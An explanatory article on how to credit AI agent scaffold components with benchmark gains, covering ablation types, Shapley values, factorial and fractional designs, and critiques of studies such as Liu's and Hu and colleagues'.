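# Ablation evidence for crediting scaffold components with gains in AI evaluation scores

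## Models, scaffolds and ablation experiments

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how the system's performance changes. People who build AI agents run these experiments to learn which part of an agent raised its test score. An agent here means a language model (a neural network that reads and writes text) together with a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let the model carry out a task over many steps. Developers often change several parts of a scaffold at once. If the score then rises, the cause could be the new planner or prompt, the extra computation the new version uses, or chance.

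The answer matters for safety as well as for product design. Some developers have said they will add safeguards or stop if a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds. A low test score is weak evidence that a model is below a threshold if a better scaffold would have raised the score.

### One run of a coding agent

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used coding benchmark of 500 tasks, drawn from issues that users filed against open-source Python projects. According to the SWE-bench project, human annotators checked that each task can be solved from the information given. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described one run step by step in a post about its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49% on the benchmark.

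The agent starts with a copy of the project from just before its maintainers resolved the issue. The scaffold gives the model a prompt with the text of the issue and a suggested way of working, and describes two tools to it: a Bash tool that runs shell commands, and an Edit tool that views, creates and changes files. The model answers with some text and a tool call. The scaffold parses the answer, executes the call and puts the result into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. The logs label the parts of a cycle thought, action and observation. In the example, the model looked over the project's files, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and ran it to confirm that the bug appeared. Then it edited the source code, ran the script again, and decided after 12 steps that it had finished.

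A run ends either with that decision or when it exceeds the model's context window, the 200,000 tokens (word fragments) that the model can process at once. Some runs went past 100 turns. The solution is then graded with unit tests that the model never saw. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that worked before. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks passed, so with 500 tasks, each pass adds 0.2 percentage points.

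Much of a scaffold consists of small decisions that few people would think to list. Anthropic's Edit tool requires absolute file paths because Anthropic noticed that models sometimes got relative paths wrong after leaving the root directory. The tool replaces a string only if it occurs exactly once in the file; otherwise it returns an error message and the model can retry. A sentence in the prompt can also raise a score without making the model a better programmer. For example, the research group Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model might otherwise reasonably rename a method and fail the hidden tests as a result.

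*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), divides all this machinery into six parts: an interface that presents observations, a manager that selects what stays in context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer that verifies work and enforces limits. In the run above, the two tools belong to the action interface and the stopping rules belong to the control loop.

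### Terms

Many sources use "harness" where others use "scaffold", and Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the field's vocabulary as having developed faster than any shared understanding of it. "Scaffold" avoids confusion with an evaluation harness, which is the infrastructure that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them.

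A component is any part of a scaffold that an experimenter can turn on, turn off or replace, such as a planner, a tool or a block of prompt text. A configuration is one set of components run with one model and one budget, and every benchmark score is for a configuration. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in an evaluation through scaffolding, prompting, tuning or extra compute.

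Researchers commonly measure a component's contribution in two ways. Write *f*(*S*) for the score of an agent with the set of components *S*, and *N* for the full set. The leave-one-out effect of component *c* is *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *c*), the loss from removing *c*. The add-one-in effect is *f*(bare system plus *c*) − *f*(bare system), the gain from adding *c* alone. The two effects are equal if *c* doesn't interact with other components, but they can differ if its effect depends on which others are present. For example, a file-search tool may help a bare agent a great deal but add nothing to an agent that already searches well.

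*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding components to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with little more than a command line. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that each require writing a whole program from scratch. With the model Qwen3.7-Max, the bare agent scored 42.88. Structured file tools alone added 4.57 points, and subagents specialised for the task (separate runs of the model to which the main agent delegates work) added 5.91. Compressing the context lowered the score by 4.86 points. All the components together added 7.37 points, less than the 10.48 that the file tools and specialised subagents would give if their effects summed. The study calls these tests ablations, but its single-component figures are add-one-in effects, measured by adding one component to the bare agent. They don't show whether removing compression from the full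 agent would raise or lower its score. Answering that requires testing more combinations, either with a factorial design or to calculate Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every order of adding it.

### Where ablation comes from

Ablation is older than computing. Tizard's *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* begins its account of the experiments with the French physiologist Pierre Flourens, who removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. When he cut away a pigeon's cerebral lobes layer by layer, its sight weakened with each cut until it was gone, and its hearing went at the same moment. He concluded in 1824 that the hemispheres act as a single organ. Tizard is sure that Flourens had removed more than the hemispheres and that infection and swelling had spread the damage further. Later physiologists used the same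 method to argue that separate functions have separate centres, but they could not agree on where the centres were. After removing the frontal lobes, Munk reported paralysis of the trunk, Ferrier reported paralysis of the head and eye muscles, and Schäfer detected no symptoms. In software too, removing one part can break its neighbours, and the experimenter then credits the missing part with work that the neighbours did.

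Allen Newell introduced the word "ablation" to AI in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Ablation requires a system that still runs with a part missing. If a program would stop without the part, researchers could replace it with a cruder one, such as brute-force search instead of an elaborate control strategy, and compare the results.

Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, recommended the same approach for learning programs under the name "lesions", with a footnote to neuroscience. Langley also urged factorial designs and expected the most surprising findings to come from interactions. Langley thought that full control over program and environment usually made repeated runs and statistical tests unnecessary. That advice does not apply to agents, because a language model's output varies from run to run, and Anthropic warns that an agent may pass a task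 once and fail it the next time.

Thirty years later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that too many papers proposed a string of tweaks without proper ablations. Sometimes a single tweak had produced the whole gain, but readers came away believing they needed all of them. Their main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that improvements earlier papers had credited to new network architectures came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Given equally careful tuning, the plain LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, beat the newer networks.

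Lipton and Steinhardt called ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, because error analysis and robustness checks help too. They also noted that the computation required can make ablation impractical. This is a serious problem for agents. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the bare agent with Qwen3.7-Max processed about 4 million prompt tokens per task, or roughly 800 million for one pass of one configuration through the benchmark.

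### The same model under different scaffolds

Guo and colleagues collected published SWE-bench Verified scores for models that had run under several scaffolds. The score ranges for the two later Claude models include a score from Anthropic's proprietary scaffold.

| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
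| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6 | 53.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 |

A 20-point difference on this benchmark is 100 of its 500 tasks. Hu and colleagues also found a gap of 19.4 points on the public leaderboard between the best and worst scaffolds for one model. The gap between Claude models in one scaffold was 22.8 points. Epoch AI concludes that performance on this benchmark depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw abilities.

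Part of the 20-point range may, however, reflect a change of model. The lowest Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry is dated 20 June 2024, while the other entries that specify a version used the upgraded model of October 2024. Without the lowest entry, the scores run from 49.0% to 53.6%, a range of 4.6 points, and the range no longer appears to narrow from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its successors.

Better evidence that scaffolds matter less for stronger models comes from comparing the same pair of scaffolds across models. In the leaderboard data in Hu and colleagues, OpenHands, a feature-rich scaffold, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. In their own experiments on 300 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, they found that the lead of another elaborate scaffold, OpenCode, shrank similarly across the Qwen models, from 6 points to 2.67. On ProgramBench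 the pattern reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better with the complex scaffold.

None of the ranges in the table comes from a controlled experiment, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Model versions, reasoning settings and retry budgets differ between entries. Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% at a medium reasoning setting. This 2.4-point difference within one model and scaffold is three times the 0.8-point difference between the higher score and the same model's score in OpenHands. Guo and colleagues nonetheless attribute a lead of 2 to 4 points for developers' proprietary scaffolds to scaffold-level decisions, in which they include compute scaling. An uncontrolled table cannot support that attribution or show which decision was responsible.

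Scaffold comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, have the same limits. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results under at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points, and for 14 of the models it was at least 10. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in the Terminus 2 scaffold and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, but Meta-Harness also used a median of 755,000 input tokens per trial, compared with 79,400 for Terminus 2. These comparisons are good evidence that scores depend on the scaffold, but they provide little evidence about which of its components cause the difference.

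SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard that compares models fairly by running all of them in mini-SWE-agent. An ablation instead holds the model fixed and varies the scaffold. It also needs a benchmark on which scores can still rise. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97.0% in September 2026, from Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, so a further component could add at most 3 points to that score.

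### Rival explanations of a gain

Suppose a developer adds a planner to an agent and the score rises by five points. The planner may have caused the gain, but a good ablation has to rule out the other explanations below. In some of them, the agent improved for a reason other than the planner, and in others it did not improve at all.

- Another component changed in the same release, or the planner helps only in the presence of some other component.
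- The new version uses more compute. The full agent that Hu and colleagues built made 131% more tool calls with Qwen3.7-Max than the bare agent did, and wrote 38% more output tokens. They argue that better-structured work explains the gain, but only a comparison at equal budgets can separate the two.
- The planner's prompt carries something useful besides planning, such as a worked example or a hint about the grading. A placebo control, which keeps the prompt's form or length and drops the supposed active content, tests for this.
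- The developer tuned the new version harder than the old one, as in the case of the LSTM. Tuning can also distort the removal itself: if everything else was adjusted to fit the planner, taking the planner out makes it look more necessary than it is.
- The model changed, through a new version or a different reasoning setting.
- Chance did it. The risk grows when a developer tries many variants and reports the best one.
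- Answers leaked. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination on SWE-bench Verified, meaning that models met the tasks in training, as high. Contamination of the model lifts the score with and without the planner, though not necessarily by the same amount. A new search tool that finds the published fix lifts only the version that has the tool.
- Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic found correct solutions that had failed because of faulty environment setup or because the system installed a patch twice. A change that happens to avoid such a fault will look like a gain in skill.

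## Dividing credit among components that interact

Suppose a coding agent passes 40% of a benchmark's tasks, and its developer adds two components. One writes a lesson to a file after each failed attempt, and the other copies the stored lessons into the prompt before the next attempt. Neither component changes the score without the other, but together they raise it to 50%.

If the developer removes the lesson writer from the full agent, the score drops back to 40%, so the writer's leave-one-out effect is 10 points. The lesson reader's effect is also 10 points, so the two effects add up to twice the gain. If the developer instead adds either component to the bare agent, the score doesn't change, so both have an add-one-in effect of zero. Both sets of measurements are correct, and the results differ because neither component raises the score without the other.

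Components that duplicate each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose either of two search tools raises the score from 40% to 50%, and having both is no better than having one. Each then has a leave-one-out effect of zero. A developer who deleted both on that evidence would lower the score by 10 points.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the first case, for an agent that plans multi-day trips with small Qwen models. Adding only a ledger that records the state of the task made no difference beyond noise. Adding both the ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs raised the score by 0.076 to 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two components seem to need each other, but the lessons file might have done as well without the ledger. Finding out requires a score with the lessons file alone, as well as scores with neither component,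 with the ledger alone, and with both.

### The formulas

As before, *f*(*S*) is the score of an agent with the set of components *S*, *N* is the full set, and ∅ is the bare system. The interaction of two components *a* and *b*, starting from the bare system, is *f*({*a*, *b*}) − *f*({*a*}) − *f*({*b*}) + *f*(∅). For the lesson writer and reader it is 50 − 40 − 40 + 40 = 10 points. For the two search tools it is 50 − 50 − 50 + 40 = −10 points. When an agent has only two components, the interaction equals either component's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one-in effect. With more components, the interaction of *a* and *b* can depend on which others are present.

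The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Imagine adding the components to the bare agent one at a time in a random order, and writing down how much the score changes when one of them, *c*, goes in. The Shapley value of *c* is the average of that change over all possible orders. With *n* components, the formula is

φ(*c*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *c*) − *f*(*S*) ],

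where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *c*, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The lesson writer goes in first in half of the orders and adds nothing, and goes in second in the other half and adds 10 points. Its Shapley value is therefore 5, and so is the reader's.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) lists the properties that make this division attractive. Two components that always contribute equally get equal credit, and the credits sum to *f*(*N*) − *f*(∅), the difference between the full and the bare system. The changes in any one order add up to this difference, so their averages do too. Leave-one-out and add-one-in effects need not add up to it.

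### All 32 subsets of five components

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of components, and few studies of agents have all of these scores. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 subsets of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of text in the system prompt. The planning block tells the model to plan its search for information before each action. The tools block defines commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The memory block asks the model to keep track of facts and gaps but does not provide a separate store for them.

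Liu's main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. The agent had at most four steps per question. The score was F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu also tested the five components on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on HotpotQA with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Selected configurations with two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 brought the total to 118 configurations.

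On HotpotQA, the bare 8B agent scored 0.047, and the agent with all five components scored 0.210. The agent with only tools scored 0.284, the highest score of any configuration. The table gives each component's credit, calculated from Liu's 32 scores.

| Component | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.027 |
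| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Sum | 0.283 | 0.204 | 0.163 |

The full agent outscored the bare one by 0.210 − 0.047 = 0.163. Only the Shapley values add up to that difference. The add-one-in effects sum to 0.283, which is 74% too high, and the leave-one-out effects sum to 0.204. Both sums can also be too low. In Liu's scores for the 70B model, the real difference is 0.271, but the add-one-in effects sum to 0.232 and the leave-one-out effects sum to 0.113.

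The measured effect of structured reasoning depends on which other components the agent has. Adding it to the bare agent raised the score by 0.052, from 0.047 to 0.099. Adding it to the agent that already had tools lowered the score by 0.067, from 0.284 to 0.217. Removing it from the full agent lowered the score by 0.068, from 0.210 to 0.142. A researcher could honestly report any of these changes as the ablation result for structured reasoning.

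The Shapley value takes in all 16 sets to which structured reasoning could be added. Its weights amount to averaging the changes within each size of set, and then averaging across the sizes:

- added to the bare agent: +0.052
- added to one other component: −0.018 on average
- added to two: +0.002
- added to three: +0.033
- added to all four: +0.068

The mean of these five numbers is 0.027 (Liu reports 0.028, but the difference could be due to rounding). Structured reasoning raised the score in 11 of the 16 cases and lowered it in the other five.

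The Shapley value divides a total gain fairly among components after the fact, but it does not predict the effect of the next change, so a positive value is not a reason to keep a component. The best agent in the experiment had only tools, and adding structured reasoning made it worse. A developer who wants the best agent needs to compare whole configurations. Someone deciding whether to remove a component from an existing product needs its leave-one-out effect, and someone starting from a bare model can begin with add-one-in effects.

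### How well Liu's conclusions hold up

The prompt block for the tools component also contains the command for submitting an answer, so the 16 configurations without tools had no defined way to submit one. Liu acknowledges that this partly explains their very low scores, and that the credit for tools also covers access to the submission protocol. Liu's data can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of that access.

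The confound also affects the other components' Shapley values, because half of the comparisons behind them come from agents that couldn't properly submit. One remedy is to treat tools as part of the bare system and divide the credit among the remaining four components. The total to be divided is then 0.210 − 0.284 = −0.074. Structured reasoning's Shapley value falls from 0.027 to 0.012, memory's falls from −0.016 to −0.044, and reflection's changes sign, from 0.004 to −0.007. Memory replaces planning as the most harmful component. These changes result solely from the choice of what to call bare. Herren and colleagues single out the choice of baseline as a recurring problem when people use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, and it is just as much of a problem for scaffolds.

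Most of the 32 scores come from one random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. When Liu repeated a selection of configurations with ten seeds, several large effects shrank or vanished. Adding structured reasoning to tools had lowered the score by 0.067 with one seed, but lowered it by only 0.018 across ten. Reflection had seemed to add 0.107 to an agent with planning, tools and structured reasoning, but averaged over ten seeds it subtracted 0.011. The main result held up. Tools alone averaged 0.233 against 0.177 for all five components, and scored higher with eight of the ten seeds (*p* = 0.023). This is decent evidence that adding all the components hurt this small model. The finer credits in the table are much less certain, and are mainly useful for showing how the three measures behave.

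Liu also infers from a regression that practitioners can assess components independently. An additive model, in which each component contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present, explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. But whether the agent has tools explains about 86% of the variance on its own. The average effects of the other four components explain a further 5 or 6 percentage points, less than the about 8 left over for interactions and noise, so the additive model is not a good guide for choosing among those four.

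Liu also fit a larger model with an interaction term for every pair of components, but it was worse than the additive model at predicting configurations held out of the fit (*R*² of 0.748, against 0.872). The larger model has 16 parameters for 32 noisy scores, so it may have predicted worse because there were too few scores to estimate the interactions, even if interactions are present.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu argues nearly the reverse, that rankings of components are unreliable because whether a component helps depends so much on which others are present. The argument relies on submodularity, the formal name for diminishing returns, which means that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Liu checked 325 such comparisons and found 183 violations, or 56.3%. About half would be violations even if the components were perfectly additive and the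 scores merely noisy. Liu's 95% interval for the rate runs from 43% to 66%, and Liu concedes that the count doesn't differ from chance.

As a fallback, the paper divides the gain from adding a component to the smaller set by the gain from adding it to the larger one. The median ratio is 0.52, while submodularity requires at least 1. This is weak evidence, since ratios of small, noisy differences will often fall below 1 anyway. The most dramatic examples, where a component switches from harmful to helpful, are the largest of 325 comparisons, and none of the top 20 is statistically significant after correction for that many tests.

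Greedy search adds whichever component helps most and stops when none does. Liu mistakenly states that on GSM8K, greedy search starting from tools stops at once and misses the best configuration because every single addition lowers the score. In Liu's table, adding reflection to tools raises the GSM8K score from 0.220 to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.430, the best result in the table. Greedy search would therefore have found the best configuration on GSM8K, and on HotpotQA it would have stopped correctly at tools alone. Components that help only together, such as the lesson writer and reader, can make greedy search miss the best configuration, but Liu's experiment is not an example of this.

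Finally, treating a score as a function of the set of components leaves out the order and wording in which the prompt presents them. In a preliminary test, Liu found that the agent with planning and tools scored 62% higher with the best order of prompt blocks than with the worst. Rewording the blocks also changed the ranking of configurations, although tools alone beat the full agent in all three wordings.

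### Additions without removals

In Liu's experiment, the full agent scored lower than one with a single component. NanoHarness, the modular agent that Hu and colleagues built on top of mini-SWE-agent, scored higher with all its components than with any one of them, for both Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the full set raised the score by 6.21 points, from 45.14 to 51.35, while the best single addition, task-specific subagents, raised it by 4.46. Liu's agents are small and answer questions in four steps, whereas NanoHarness writes whole programs over a hundred or more steps with much stronger models. Because the studies differ in model, task and type of component, they can't show which difference matters. Liu's results suggest that the model may matter, since tools alone and the full agent scored almost the same with Claude Haiku 4.5.

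Hu and colleagues measured NanoHarness's components only as additions to the bare agent, and whether their figures suggest that the components overlap or reinforce one another depends on which ones are summed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the file tools gained 3.54 points and the task-specific subagents 4.46, for a total of 8.00. The full agent gained only 6.21, which suggests overlap. But the full agent also compresses its context, and compression alone lowered the score by 3.85 points. Including it reduces the sum to 4.15, less than the full gain, which suggests reinforcement. The figures for Qwen3.7-Max follow the same pattern, with the sum dropping below the full gain once it includes compression. A complete sum would also need planning, skills and general-purpose subagents. Hu and colleagues describe planning's gains as small and the general-purpose subagents as harmful.

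Compression's role in the full agent is the hardest to guess. When it was the only addition, it cut Qwen3.7-Max's prompt tokens by 54% and its steps by 41%. Yet the full agent, which also had compression, used 16% more prompt tokens and took 28% more steps than the bare agent. One possible explanation is that each subagent starts with a fresh history, so the main history seldom grows long enough to trigger compression. In that case compression might do little harm in the full agent, and running NanoHarness once without it would largely settle the question.

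The same ambiguity appears in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. An AI agent improved a minimal scaffold over ten rounds, raising the score by 7.3 points. Lin and colleagues then added the new components to the original scaffold one at a time. Three of them raised the score: tools, long-term memory, and middleware that controls the run. Their separate gains sum to 11.1 points, 3.8 more than the full system gained. Lin and colleagues take this shortfall as a sign that the components interfere with each other. They may well be right, but the full system also includes a rewritten system prompt, which lowered the score when they tested it alone and could account for some of the difference.

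Other designs remove components from a working system, but never two at once. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four models on two benchmarks. They crossed five ways of managing context with four sizes of context window, giving 160 settings across the models and benchmarks. In another 16 settings, they removed either planning or the predefined file tools from one fixed configuration. The crossed settings revealed an interaction in which context management helped most when the window was small, mainly by preventing runs from overflowing it. The separate removals can't show whether planning matters more to an agent that has only a command line, because no setting lacks both planning and the file tools.

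Some combinations of components are impossible. In Fan and colleagues' agent, one mechanism replaces old tool outputs with short stubs and another retrieves the originals on request. Without the stubs, there would be nothing to retrieve. A Shapley value over all the mechanisms would need a score for an agent with retrieval but no stubs, so an experimenter has to merge the two mechanisms into one component or average only over orders in which stubs are added before retrieval.

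In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced modules instead of removing them, which has the advantage that every combination is a complete agent. Their agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and in the baseline a weak model, Llama3-8B-instruct, runs all four. They assigned modules to a stronger model in all 16 combinations and computed each module's Shapley value from the success rates. The value for planning therefore measures how much the agent gains from having a better model do the planning, not how much it gains from having a planning module at all.

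### Fractional designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of components, so each added component doubles the number of configurations. NanoHarness has six switchable components if the two kinds of subagent count separately. Hu and colleagues ran eight configurations: the bare agent, the bare agent with each component added alone, and the full agent. Removing each component alone from the full agent would add six more, for a total of 14. A full factorial design would need 64. If each configuration used as many prompt tokens as the bare agent did with Qwen3.7-Max, about 800 million per pass, running all 64 once would take about 51 billion.

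A fractional factorial design runs a planned subset of the combinations, often half or a quarter, usually to estimate main effects. A component's main effect, another measure of credit, is the average score of all configurations that have it minus the average score of all that lack it. In Liu's HotpotQA data, the main effect of structured reasoning is 0.012, less than half its Shapley value, because the main effect weights all 16 comparisons equally, while the Shapley value gives extra weight to those with nearly bare or nearly full agents.

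Testing only a fraction of the possible component combinations causes aliasing. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains aliasing as linear dependence. Some effects always vary together in the combinations that remain, so they can't be estimated separately. A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, indicates which effects are mixed. At resolution IV, main effects are not mixed with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are mixed with one another. At resolution V, two-way interactions are mixed only with interactions of three or more components.

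*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a resolution IV design on a real scaffold. The agent writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. The study added four components to Claude Code: semantic search over the documentation, a check that blocks the agent from finishing with an invalid file, a validator the agent can call at will, and a cheatsheet of GEOS vocabulary in the prompt. It tested eight of the 16 possible combinations, with three runs of each on 17 tasks. The score is the similarity between the agent's file and a reference file, from 0 to 1.

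All eight of these configurations have an even number of components (none, two or all four). If a present component is coded as +1 and an absent one as −1, the product of the four numbers is always +1, so the product for search and the finishing check always equals the product for the validator and the cheatsheet. The estimated interaction for a pair is the average score where its product is +1 minus the average where it is −1. These two pairs therefore always get the same estimate from the eight scores. The other four pairs match up in the same way.

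The main effects were −0.037 for semantic search, +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for the cheatsheet and −0.008 for the finishing check. Only the harm from search stands out. The largest of the three interaction estimates, calculated from the published scores, is −0.010, about as large as the main effects of the other three components. It could mean that search gets in the way of the finishing check, or that the validator and the cheatsheet duplicate each other. Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design because removing one component at a time can't reveal two components that help only in combination. But their eight scores cover only a fraction of the full design, so they can be used to detect that some pair interacts but not to determine which of the two pairs it is.

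They also ran one configuration outside the fraction, with every component except search. An additive model based on the eight scores predicted 0.923 for it. The actual score was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across the three runs, so there was no sign of a large interaction in this check. Any fractional design can include the same safeguard by running just one missing configuration and comparing its score with the prediction.

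Liu's complete table is a harsher test, because it shows what a fraction would have missed. Keeping only the 16 configurations with an odd number of components gives a resolution V design, the best possible half. This half puts the main effect of tools at 0.158, close to the 0.162 from all 32 configurations. For structured reasoning it gives 0.003, while the discarded half gives 0.020 and the full design 0.012. Each half's estimate mixes the effect of structured reasoning with the four-way interaction among the other four components, plus noise. A half fraction would have identified the dominant component but been nearly useless for judging one with a small effect.

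Researchers usually justify fractional designs by the hierarchy principle, which assumes that interactions among many factors are small enough to ignore. Whether this holds for scaffolds is an open question. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) also describes a result by Pashley and Bind that weakens one common reason for using a fraction. If effects are the same for every unit (for an agent, every task), a fractional design and a full design with the same total number of runs estimate effects with equal precision. Running 16 configurations twice therefore estimates main effects no more precisely than running 32 configurations once, and the 32 also provide estimates of the interactions.

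A fractional design saves the work of building and checking more configurations. In a laboratory experiment, that work can be most of the cost. In a modular agent, turning a component off may take one line in a settings file, and most of the money is spent on tokens. A team that can afford to run a half fraction twice should therefore usually run the full design once. The fraction makes sense when running every combination even once is too expensive, or when each combination needs its own engineering. A team can also complete the full design by running one half first and the other later, but this works only if nothing that affects the scores, such as a hosted model, changes between the two halves.

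Fractional factorial designs work best as a first screen. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) tested five training settings in 16 runs instead of 32 and used the results to estimate main effects only. It then examined interactions in a separate experiment with one setting held fixed. In health care, the ENACT trial, described in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), also used a fractional design to choose candidates for later trials in real clinics. It tested six changes to the feedback that clinicians receive on their performance, using 32 of 64 combinations and 638 participants.

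Testing even fewer combinations limits what the results can show. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 prompt components on GSM8K using 21 of the 455 possible three-component prompts. Because every prompt has exactly three components, adding one means dropping another. The results can therefore rank the components against each other, but they can't show that any of them is better than nothing.

Resource limits can also leave an experiment incomplete. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations but completed 167, mainly because of limits on how fast it could call the model. The completed runs were still enough to estimate all 22 main effects and 28 two-way interactions, though with less statistical power for one option that the experiment never reached. If different runs had been missing, some effects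 could have been impossible to separate.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that factorial experiments are worth running when the budget allows, but that a series of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a component. That is sound advice for a sceptic. If a developer credits a planner with a five-point gain, and removing the planner doesn't lower the score, the full agent evidently doesn't need it. A developer who wants to claim that the planner contributed three of the five points needs more evidence. They must test all four combinations if there are two components, and if there are six, they must either test all 64 or justify assuming that the interactions a smaller design ignores are small.

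## Testing whether a component's content matters: ReAct and chain of thought

Suppose a team tests six components in a full factorial design, running all 64 combinations, and finds that its planner adds three points. The planner consists of an instruction, a worked example of a plan, and a few hundred tokens that the model writes before it acts. Even in this design, every run includes all three or none of them, so the team can't tell whether the content of the plans contributes to the gain.

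A placebo control can separate the plans from the rest by keeping the component's form or length and dropping its content, much as a drug trial gives some patients a sugar pill. Comparing three versions of the agent then splits the component's total effect into two parts:

full − none = (full − placebo) + (placebo − none).

Separating the effect of a component's content from the effect of its form, which includes any extra tokens, turns or computation, requires scores for the agent with the full component, with a placebo version and with neither. If the placebo version scores as well as the full one, the content isn't helping. But without a score for the agent that has neither, nobody can tell whether the form helps or both versions do harm.

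The split also assumes that the placebo is inert, but text seldom is, because a language model may follow any sentence in its prompt as an instruction or copy it as a pattern.

### ReAct with and without thoughts

ReAct is a prompting method that lets an agent write thoughts between its actions. Each thought is added to the text the model reads before its next step, but doesn't change the environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the agent might have to put an apple on a side table. One thought could list the likely places for an apple, and a later one could note that the agent has the apple and now needs the table. The model learns this format from a few complete, human-written examples in its prompt.

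Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested ReAct with PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Their ablation, called Act, deleted the thoughts from the prompt examples and left everything else in place. For each of ALFWorld's six task types, they wrote three examples and made six prompts, each from a different ordered pair. On 134 games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time and the best Act prompt 45%. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best Act prompt.

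ReAct and Act used the same examples, so comparing them is a fair test of the thoughts. ReAct won all six paired comparisons, by a relative average of 62%, which puts the Act average at roughly 35%. The size of the gap is less certain, because the headline difference of 26 points compares each method's best prompt. The scores for single task types, which seem to be the best of six for each type, average 75% for ReAct and 64% for Act, a difference of 11 points.

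The thoughts helped much less on questions that the agent answered by searching Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 27.4 and Act 25.7, while plain chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing without searching, scored 29.4 and answering directly scored 28.7. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct scored 60.9, Act 58.9 and chain of thought 56.3. The thoughts helped more on WebShop, a simulated online store, raising the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%.

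ReAct scored two points lower than chain of thought on HotpotQA, and Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures they sampled and none of the ReAct failures. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the agent repeated itself, caused 47% of the ReAct failures and only 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. Searching prevented the inventions, while the rigid alternation of thought and action led to more reasoning errors. Neither effect can be seen from the total scores alone.

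Yao and colleagues also ran an early test of whether the content of the thoughts matters. They rewrote the ALFWorld thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system, so that each thought only restated what the agent could see and what it still had to do. The best of these prompts reached 53% and the average was 48%, compared with 71% and 57% for ReAct. Agents with the rewritten thoughts often misjudged when they had finished a subgoal or where an object was likely to be, which suggests that the planning and common sense in the original thoughts contributed to ReAct's higher scores. But the rewritten thoughts were also more frequent than the originals, so the test changed both frequency and content.

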